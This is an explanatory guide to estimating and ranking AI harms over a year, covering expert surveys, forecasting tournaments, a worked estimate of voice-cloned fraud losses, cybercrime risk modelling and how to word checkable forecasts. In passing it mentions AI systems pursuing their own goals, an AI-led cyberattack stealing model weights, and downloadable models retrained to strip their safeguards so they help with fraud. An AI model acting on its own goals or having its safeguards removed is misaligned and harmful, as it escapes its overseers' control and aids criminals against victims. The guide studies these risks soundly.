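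Ranking by the chance of catastrophe therefore gives a different list. Dangerous capabilities and weapons stay at the top, and power centralisation moves up to third. AI systems pursuing their own goals, which were outside the top five by mean severity, are level with competitive dynamics at about 17%. Governance failures, at about 14%, also rank above false information, which drops to seventh or lower. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) used this ordering. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the interactive chart on the project's website, also sorts by catastrophe by default, though visitors can switch it to mean severity. The chart's top five can therefore differ from the paper's, even though both use the same survey.

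The ranking also depends on the scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls from about 17% to 7%, while environmental harm stays at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One participant noticed that answers tended to shift by a round 5 or 10 points between scenarios and wondered how much of that was habit.

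The 24 risks overlap, so their chances can't be combined as if they were independent. A terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a reckless race between companies would do most of its damage through other risks on the list. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The researchers didn't ask for an overall probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

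### Why overreliance came both 8th and 20th

After the detailed ratings, respondents could each choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th on this question but 20th by mean severity.

Only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field because those risks were in the news or easy to imagine. They also suggest that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about.

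The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten areas covers loneliness, lost skills or psychological harm. An expert could count suicides as physical harm and lawyers' invented citations as financial loss, but had no obvious category for a teenager who stops seeing friends. One participant described overreliance as something that "evolves silently" and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. That is a reason for concern, but it is hard to express as a number of deaths or dollars.

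A count of top-three choices also differs from an average because a risk can rank fairly high when a minority worry about it a great deal, even if everyone else thinks it trivial. Overreliance could have ranked 8th this way. Only 21.6% of the experts chose the fifth most common concern, so at least 78% left overreliance out of their top three.

The study's data are public, so someone could test the first explanation by checking whether the 111 specialists chose overreliance as often as everyone else did. If they did, unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain its higher place. Meanwhile, a compiler who counts psychological harm shouldn't use the 20th place as evidence that dependence on chatbots is minor.

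### Who answered, and what counted as a catastrophe

To join the panel, people needed two years' work on AI risk or three substantial publications about it. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whom the researchers emailed or other participants nominated, 20% completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, and perhaps more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it. Panelists rated only the risks they specialized in, such as cyberattacks or misaligned AI. This brings detailed knowledge to the ratings, but it may raise all of them, and nobody knows whether it raises them equally.

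The researchers set a standard for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on its severity. The experts differed sharply over how many points to give catastrophe, especially for risks with no precedent. The severity list averages these conflicting opinions, so it is wrong to report that "experts agree" on its order.

A larger problem is that "catastrophic" covers outcomes that are hard to equate. The scale treats a million deaths as equal to a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, so the money threshold is about a hundred times lower than the death threshold. The intangible harms may be mismatched in the other direction. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in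 severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. Experts commenting on fraud and on cyberattacks wrote that AI-related losses already exceeded "$20b per year", which they treated as catastrophic, presumably because five such years add up to $100 billion. Axios, however, reported that a catastrophe meant a single event of that size, which would exclude steady losses to ordinary criminals.

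Recent figures suggest that cybercrime losses could easily pass the threshold without anyone dying. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert on the institute's panel expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. Interpolating between these forecasts gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If criminals used AI to cause three-fifths of those losses, crimes reported to one country's police would be enough to pass the threshold. The published averages don't separate financial losses from deaths, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks can't be taken as a 21% chance of a million deaths.

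### What forecasters and other panels expect

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 forecasters. About half were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. They had to write out their reasons and try to persuade one another, and the organisers rewarded accuracy. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%.

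The MIT panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the AI experts' figure and over 2,000 times the superforecasters'. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, 800 times the MIT study's death threshold. The tournament's definition also did not count financial losses. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

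Some of the gap arises because the tournament figures are medians, whereas Saeri and colleagues report means. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, which lets it track how their views change. In May and June 2026 it asked them about two sizes of disaster. The table compares the experts' answers with the earlier figures.

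| Survey | What counts | Deadline | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.35% |
| Standing panel, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Standing panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 1% |
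| Standing panel, 2026 | One AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

The last row allows a fairer comparison with the MIT study. The experts gave 62% for 2050 and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% for 2031. Superforecasters gave 70% for 2050 and the same one in four, which makes about 18%. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, but both results are close to the MIT panel's figures, and here the superforecasters are slightly more worried than the experts.

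The two groups probably still disagree somewhat. The standing panel's 16% covers every way AI could cause such an event, and 50 deaths are enough to qualify. The MIT experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths, though they could also count gradual losses and damage to democracy. They seem more worried than the panel, but by far less than a factor of 60.

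People who answer the same question also disagree widely. The tournament's AI experts rated the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 as 35 times as likely as its superforecasters did. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* is a better guide. In it, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the standing panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A probability from a single expert therefore depends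 heavily on which expert is asked.

We can't yet use track records to decide whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

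The World Economic Forum's survey ranks AI 30th among risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. These ranks show how respondents compare AI with risks such as war, trade disputes and extreme weather, but do not measure its probability. A risk can also rise in the ranking because others fall. "Geoeconomic confrontation", which covers sanctions and trade wars, drops from 1st over two years to 19th over ten, which moves every risk it falls below up one place. Respondents were also more worried about AI over the longer period, since the Forum reports that its severity score had one of the largest increases between the two periods.

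The two-year list, which runs to 2028, looks like the closest match for a ranking of 2027. But respondents may have counted some of AI's harms under misinformation (2nd) or cyber insecurity (6th), and the survey doesn't include a figure for AI's share of either. The ten-year list can't replace the two-year list, because respondents could rank AI 5th without expecting it to cause any harm in 2027.

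### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the public and a group of risk experts to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest. The experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles 1st. Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths, while the public's depended on other qualities of the hazard.

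One of these qualities was dread, the fear of something uncontrollable that could kill many people at once. Another was unfamiliarity, meaning that the hazard was new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people saw them as familiar and voluntary and thought them much less risky. Dread was more strongly linked to perceived risk than unfamiliarity was. Dread, the likelihood that an accident would be fatal and the number of deaths people expected together predicted the public's ratings almost perfectly.

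An AI agent that breaks into power stations has the qualities that frighten people in this way. It is new, invisible, outside the victim's control and could black out a city. A faulty default setting in a hospital's note-taking software has none of these qualities, even if it injures more people in 2027. Readers will tend to expect the agent at the top of the list, and a writer may put it there for the same reason without realizing why.

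Slovic's group took laypeople's judgements seriously. These judgements were consistent, and they took account of things a death count leaves out, such as the chance of a huge disaster and the danger to future generations. Those are good reasons to rank the agent high on a list of later dangers. On a list of harm done in one year, the writer has already counted them through likelihood and severity, so adding dread would count them twice.

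Experts may judge the risks of AI less accurately than they judged those of cars and X-rays. Slovic's experts had death statistics to go by, but most AI hazards have none, so specialists, like everyone else, have to imagine scenarios and judge how believable they seem. Liking a technology can also distort judgement. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies this kind of rating to AI, notes that across many technologies people tend to see the useful ones as safe. A writer who relies on a chatbot all day therefore has reason to doubt their own low risk score for chatbots.

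### Ranking without a panel

A writer working alone can't recruit 272 experts but can still use the most important parts of the method. The easiest is to write down an estimate and a range for every entry before reading anyone else's list, because someone who has seen "21.5%" in a headline will find it hard to think of 0.5% as a serious answer.

It also helps to replace frightening names with neutral descriptions, such as "2% chance of an event that injures 200 people" instead of "rogue AI agent attacks the grid", and rank the descriptions alone. If an entry drops several places without its name, the writer should look for evidence that justifies the higher rank, and keep the lower rank if there is none. A separate dread score for each entry, kept out of the total, shows which ranks to check first.

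For hazards with a record, last year's figure and the recent trend are a good starting point for a forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve, so assuming no change would be a bad way to predict what new models can do.

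The tournament's clearest lesson for a lone writer is to ask other people for forecasts, because the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Five people won't improve a forecast as much as 169 did, but a writer can email five easily. They should come from different backgrounds and include at least one sceptic.

Suppose the writer asks a fraud investigator, a banker, a police officer, a security engineer and a sceptical economist how many Americans will lose money to cloned-voice calls in 2027. They reply 5,000, 20,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 900,000. The median is 30,000, but the mean is 203,000, far above four of the five estimates. The writer then sends everyone the numbers and reasons without names. The person who said 900,000 realises they counted calls instead of victims and changes the answer to 45,000. The economist stays at 5,000, arguing that callers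 have always impersonated relatives and most victims would have paid without a cloned voice. The median is still 30,000, but the estimates now range from 5,000 to 60,000. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many of the losses to blame on AI, and the writer should explain it when publishing the range.

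## Estimating whether a technology will cause harm within the period

An expert who gives a 5% chance that an AI tool will shut down a hospital next year is combining several guesses about what the tool can do, who will get hold of it, and how well hospitals defend themselves. Someone who disagrees with the estimate can't tell which guess is wrong. Writing the guesses down separately makes the estimate easier to check, and often changes it.

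### Six questions

Six questions cover most AI hazards:

1. Will the capability exist early enough in the period to matter?
2. Will someone release it, or will it leak?
3. How many people will use it?
4. How often will its use go wrong, or serve to hurt somebody?
5. How much damage will each case do?
6. What will defenders do about it?

For a rare event, the answers form a chain of probabilities. Suppose the question is whether criminals will use an AI agent to shut down an American hospital's computers in 2027 and injure a patient as a result. A compiler might give an 80% chance that a good enough agent exists by the summer. If it does, there is a 70% chance that criminals can get it, then a 60% chance that a gang tries it on a hospital, a 40% chance that an attack gets past the defences, and a 30% chance that the shutdown injures someone. All of these numbers are invented. Multiplied together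 they give

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.04, or 4%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Basing the 40% on how hospitals cope with today's tools would be a mistake, because by that step the gang already has a better tool.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote a shorter formula from other researchers that multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows. They prefer smaller steps, which are each easier to estimate, but they accept that a detailed chain always leaves out some routes to harm. An expert estimating the overall risk directly might have allowed for those routes unconsciously.

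Long chains are also sensitive to consistent bias. If the compiler above had put the probability of every step ten percentage points higher, the answer would have been 10% instead of 4%. Overlooking a route to the harm matters less here. A separate 2% chance that the same harm comes about through, say, a hospital's own AI agent would raise the total to 1 − 0.96 × 0.98, or about 6%. A useful check on the result is the *base rate*, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in the past. If gangs without AI already injure patients this way every year, 4% is probably too low.

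For a harm as common as voice-cloned fraud, the compiler has to estimate an amount instead.

### Voice-cloned fraud in the United States

How much money will American adults lose in 2027 to callers who use a cloned voice? The question leaves out companies, and also investment videos with a cloned celebrity, which would make the total much larger. The latest full year with figures is 2025, so the estimate starts there. The loss is

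attempts × success rate × average loss per victim.

**Attempts.** In the survey behind Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 41% of adults said that scammers tried to reach them at least once a day. With about 265 million adults, that makes at least 40 billion attempts a year by every method. (An AP-NORC poll found 58%, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), which would make it 56 billion.)

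Nobody has counted how many of these attempts use a cloned voice. Gallup found that 15% of successful scams began with a phone call and that 12% involved AI or a deepfake, as far as the victims could tell. If AI is as common in phone scams as in others, 1.8% of successful scams began with a call and involved AI. Some of those will have used AI to write messages instead of to clone a voice, so 1.8% can serve as the high value.

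The low value comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its internet crime centre. People reported losing $893 million to crimes involving AI. A little over $5 million of that, or 0.6%, was lost to "distress" scams, where the caller poses as a relative in trouble, though it isn't clear that all of those callers used cloning. Taking 0.6% of Gallup's 12% gives a low value of 0.07%. A middle value of 0.35% is about five times the low value and a fifth of the high one.

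**Success rate.** Gallup estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to a scam in 2025, which gives a middle value of 3.8 victims per 10,000 attempts. The low value is based on the FBI's 452,868 complaints of online fraud. Gallup found that victims report 7% of scams to federal law enforcement, so those complaints would imply about 6.5 million victims, or 1.6 per 10,000. The middle value is about 2.4 times the low one, and multiplying it by 2.4 again gives the high value of 9.

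The high value would rise further if it used the count in the Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), which reports that 87.5 million adults experienced a scam in a year. But their unrefunded losses came to $42.7 billion, compared with Gallup's total of $68 billion, so many of the additional people it counted must have lost little or nothing. Multiplying the Aspen Institute's number of victims by Gallup's average loss would give a total several times larger than either survey found.

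**Loss per victim.** Dividing $68 billion by 15.1 million victims gives a mean loss of about $4,500. Half of the scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less, but a few very large losses raise the mean, which is the figure needed to estimate a total. Cloned-voice calls may cost victims more or less than the average scam, because one phone call rarely extracts as much as a long investment fraud, but a frightened grandparent may hand over their savings. The range of a factor of three in each direction is an assumption.

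| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice attempts | 28 million | 140 million | 720 million |
| Victims per 10,000 attempts | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Average loss | $1,500 | $4,500 | $13,500 |
| Victims | 4,500 | 53,000 | 650,000 |
| Total loss in 2025 | $7 million | $240 million | $8.7 billion |

The middle figure of 140 million attempts is probably far too high, since a fraudster first has to find a recording of the right person. The success rate is probably too low, since a call made with such a recording is more convincing than a mass text message. These errors cancel out because the 0.35% comes from data on people who lost money, so 1.4 million calls with 380 victims per 10,000 would give the same total.

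The outer columns are hard to believe because they need every input to be low or every input to be high. The low total is barely above what victims reported to the FBI, and most victims don't report. The high total exceeds $6.3 billion, the Consumer Federation of America's estimate for all AI-enabled fraud, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

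Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, is more informative.

| Input changed | Total with its low value | Total with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | $48 million | $1.2 billion |
| Success rate | $100 million | $570 million |
| Average loss | $80 million | $720 million |

More than half of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts, and nearly all of that comes from not knowing what share use a cloned voice. Surveying victims about whether they recognised the caller's voice would improve this estimate more than any amount of research into average losses.

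Projecting from 2025 to 2027 requires one more assumption, about how fast cloned-voice fraud will grow. It might stay level if banks hold suspicious payments and families agree on passwords, or it might quadruple as the tools improve. Doubling is a reasonable middle value, and gives about 106,000 victims and $480 million in losses.

The compiler can now combine the ranges. Suppose each one has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and overestimates and underestimates by a given factor are equally likely. The 90% range for losses from voice cloning in 2027 is then roughly $50 million to $4.6 billion, and the chance that they exceed $1 billion is about 30%. These figures rest on several guesses.

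A ranking by expected harm should use the mean of this distribution, about $1.2 billion, instead of the median, $480 million. The mean is higher because there is a small chance of very large losses. Discarding totals above $12.6 billion, twice the Consumer Federation's figure for all AI fraud, lowers the mean to about $1 billion. Using medians for some entries and means for others will rank the uncertain ones wrongly.

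### How the period changes the order

For events that happen occasionally, a rate is easier to work with than a probability. A rate of 0.05 a year means one event every twenty years on average. If events occur independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rate × years),

where exp(−*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power −*x*. A rate of 0.05 gives 4.9% for one year and 22.1% for five.

Hazards with constant rates rank in the same order over any period, but the order can depend on the period when rates change over time, as they usually do for AI hazards. If a rate varies, the compiler adds up the yearly rates before applying the formula. The next table compares three invented hazards.

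| Hazard | Yearly rate | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the maker will fix by December | 0.10, then zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| A steady danger | 0.05 every year | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| A new capability that is spreading | 0.01, doubling every year | 1.0% | 26.7% |

The one-year list puts the flaw first and the new capability last, and the five-year list reverses the order completely.

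The formula also works backwards, so it can turn an estimate for several years into one for a single year. The experts in MIT's survey gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. At a constant rate, that implies a 4.7% chance in the first year. If the rate doubles every year, the chance in the first year is only 0.8%. Experts who expect AI to keep improving presumably believe something closer to the second pattern, so converting their 21.5% to "about 4% next year" would probably overstate the risk they expect.

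### Modelling cybercrime step by step

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed method so far for this kind of estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that specify an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
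3. Estimate all four for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, usually scores on standard tests, that indicate how much AI could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiply them to get a distribution of yearly damage.

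Small changes to several factors can multiply into a large change in risk. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs victims $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of gangs by 20%, the attempts per gang by 50%, the success rate to 7% and the damage per success by 10%, the yearly damage rises to about $55 million, nearly three times as much.

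Because step 3 includes an AI-free estimate, the result measures what AI adds. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and one scenario.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. It measured AI ability with two sets of hacking tasks, including Cybench, which is drawn from professional competitions. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. The expected damage from phishing rose the most, because AI can research targets and write personal messages. None of the four factors was the main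 cause of the increase across all nine scenarios.

Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Because one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, the researchers had a language model estimate the other eight by playing five different cybersecurity specialists.

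Simulated and human experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. The fraud example has the same weakness because its most uncertain estimate is a count.

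In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk, which the simulated experts may also explain. They argued that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the AI-free estimates had. This left out the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent fall does not reflect any effect of AI on the risk.

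Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method handles extreme losses poorly and assumes that the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. The estimates also go out of date quickly. The "current" AI in the study completed 55% of the Cybench tasks, while the best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. For a 2027 ranking, the study's other setting is probably the better guide. It assumes an AI that can reliably do every task in both sets, and its estimated risks are significantly higher.

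Someone compiling a ranking can mainly reuse this work's structure. Its four factors and a comparison case without AI fit on one page, and they show whether two people disagree about the number of criminals or about how capable those criminals will be.

### Projecting incident counts

Another approach, which takes less work, is to extend the trend in recorded incidents. A hackathon team did this in January 2026 with the AI Incident Database and projected that the yearly count would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, which is growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years. They expected malicious use, misinformation and system failures to grow fastest.

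The team used *Poisson regression*, a standard method for modeling counts, and assumed that the expected number of incidents is multiplied by a constant factor every year. They let the factor change in 2021, when the count began to climb steeply, and gave recent years more weight. The latest year was incomplete, so they scaled up its count using the usual monthly pattern of reports. They used a second model to split the total among types of harm.

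The basic Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, which makes its ranges too narrow. If the expected count is 233, the number recorded in 2024, the model's standard deviation is the square root of 233, about 15, or under 7%. Real counts vary more than that, partly because reporters look for similar cases after a scandal. The team widened their ranges to reflect the model's errors in tests on 2022 to 2024, though three years is a short test for a projection that runs to 2030. The model didn't beat a simple recent average every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

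A larger problem for ranking dangers is that the model predicts database entries, which rise with the rate of reporting as well as with harm. If the count grows by 50% in a year, harm may have risen by 50%, or harm may have risen by 20% and the rate of reporting by 25%, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. One person had compiled about half of the reports, so the count could rise or fall with that person's free time even if the danger of AI stayed the same.

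Official crime figures are open to the same doubt. AI featured in 2.2% of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 (22,364), while 12% of the scams in Gallup's survey involved AI. Some of the gap may be because the FBI's total includes crimes other than scams, but victims may also not think to mention AI on a complaint form unless asked. The FBI first counted AI complaints in 2025, so there is no trend yet. If the 2026 figure is much higher, part of the rise will come from people learning to mention AI.

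A projection like this is still useful for predicting next year's count, which an incident database's staff may need. Using it as evidence about harm requires a second source that doesn't depend on reporters, such as a repeated survey.

### Why forecasters misjudge releases and uptake

Capability is the part of the six questions that forecasters predict best. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

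| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
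| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and AI research were almost exact. Hacking ability arrived earlier than expected, and software repair somewhat later. The revenue forecast, the survey's closest equivalent to a forecast of uptake, was too low by nearly half.

The out-of-date starting figure for revenue explains only part of the error. Revenue was actually around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Although the respondents were unusually inclined to expect fast progress, many expected revenue only to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

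The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help with weapons to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI judges that they were wrong. Three questions are too few to show that respondents were generally too cautious. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

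That last case illustrates why deployment is hard to predict. Base rates help predict what thousands of burglars will do, but only a handful of companies decide when to release the most capable models, and one of them can cancel a release or change its rules in an afternoon. Even forecasts of benchmark scores can depend on guesses about company policy as much as about technology. Some respondents underestimated the Cybench score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

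Release dates matter a lot for a one-year forecast. Suppose a company is equally likely to release a tool in any month of 2027, and criminals need three months to adapt it. On average, criminals would have about three and a half months to use it before the year ends. A forecaster who assumed twelve months of use would overstate the harm more than threefold.

Criminals can take up a technology suddenly when its price falls. In the fraud example, 3.8 victims per 10,000 attempts and an average loss of $4,500 earn the fraudster about $1.70 per attempt. Nobody will make convincing calls in bulk if each one costs $3 in labour and software, but the same fraud becomes profitable if the cost falls to $1, even though the technology may be no better than before. A compiler should therefore consider what an attack costs and earns, as well as whether it is possible.

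Releasing a model for anyone to download is harder to reverse, because the company can't withdraw copies already on people's computers. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested fourteen language models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most gave little usable help with romance scams, impersonating executives or identity theft. The two most helpful were downloadable models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. For crimes like these, the date a capability reaches downloadable models probably matters more than the date a leading company first announces it. The tests covered only text, so they don't measure how much cloned voices help.

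### How quickly people and institutions take up AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers there have good reasons for caution.

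The revenue figures are weaker evidence against this view than they seem. Customers paid AI companies almost five times as much after a year, but the figures don't measure what customers did with the product. A business can buy a subscription for every employee and carry on as before. Stronger evidence of fast adoption comes from individuals, who can start using a chatbot without redesigning a workplace. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans who use a chatbot each week rose about sevenfold in two years.

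Criminals are more like those individuals than like a hospital or a power company. They have no procurement department or regulator, and they lose only a few hours if a tool fails. Gallup's 12% suggests that AI had already become an ordinary part of fraud by 2025, even allowing for victims who were wrong about whether it was used. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved, in which case the true share could be higher.

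The two positions conflict less if the compiler considers who must adopt a technology before it can do harm. When an institution must adopt it, as with software that decides welfare claims or controls a power grid, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to assume slow uptake within a single year. For scams, nudify apps and companion chatbots, one person with a phone is enough, and the revenue forecasts suggest allowing for faster growth than seems natural. Medical advice from chatbots also belongs in the fast group, because patients use it without waiting for cautious hospitals to approve it.

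Institutions' slowness to adopt AI also limits harm less than it seems to, because many of the defenders are institutions. A bank that takes three years to approve an AI tool for its own staff may take as long to install a system that detects cloned voices. In the fraud example, a compiler who expects banks to move that slowly should raise the growth factor for 2027 above two.

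## Wording the forecast so that it can be graded

After estimating how much harm a hazard will do next year, a compiler has to word the estimate so that someone can check it when the year is over. Many published warnings can't be checked. Someone who writes "AI scams could explode in 2027" can claim to have been right whatever happens, because "explode" doesn't specify a number of scams and "could" allows for no increase.

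### What a checkable entry contains

A checkable entry needs an event or a threshold, a deadline, a source that will settle the matter, and a probability. The scam warning might become:

> There is a 55% chance that the annual report of the FBI's internet crime centre will show that victims reported losses of at least $2 billion from crimes involving AI in 2027.

The FBI's figure for 2025 was $893 million, so this writer expects reported losses to more than double in two years. The 55% is invented. Someone who thinks it is too high can forecast 20% instead, and in 2028 they can both check whose forecast was closer.

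The event needs the most careful wording. The example of a bad question in FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* is whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand to London". That could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. "AI agents will attack hospitals" is just as unclear, because it could mean a laboratory demonstration, an attempted break-in or an injured patient.

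Forecasters who don't distinguish between related outcomes can be right about one but record a prediction about another that proves wrong. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find customers. Investment instead roughly doubled, to $3 billion. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* acknowledges that doubts about the product may still prove justified, and concludes that a forecast about robots must specify whether it concerns capability, deployment, costs or funding.

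The forecasting site Metaculus recommends what it calls the Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that has trouble passing, since nobody has said how to tell goals the creators supplied from goals they didn't. The usual remedy is to replace one broad question with several narrow ones.

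An entry can pass this test and still be impossible to grade. For example, the State of AI Report forecasts that in 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make a model work) of a leading laboratory's closed model. A clairvoyant would know whether this had happened, but everyone else would depend on the laboratory noticing the theft and admitting to it.

That is why the wording should name the source. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* revises "Will Congress do a good job?" twice, first to ask whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on a given date, and then to ask whether a named newspaper's tracker will put it above 40%.

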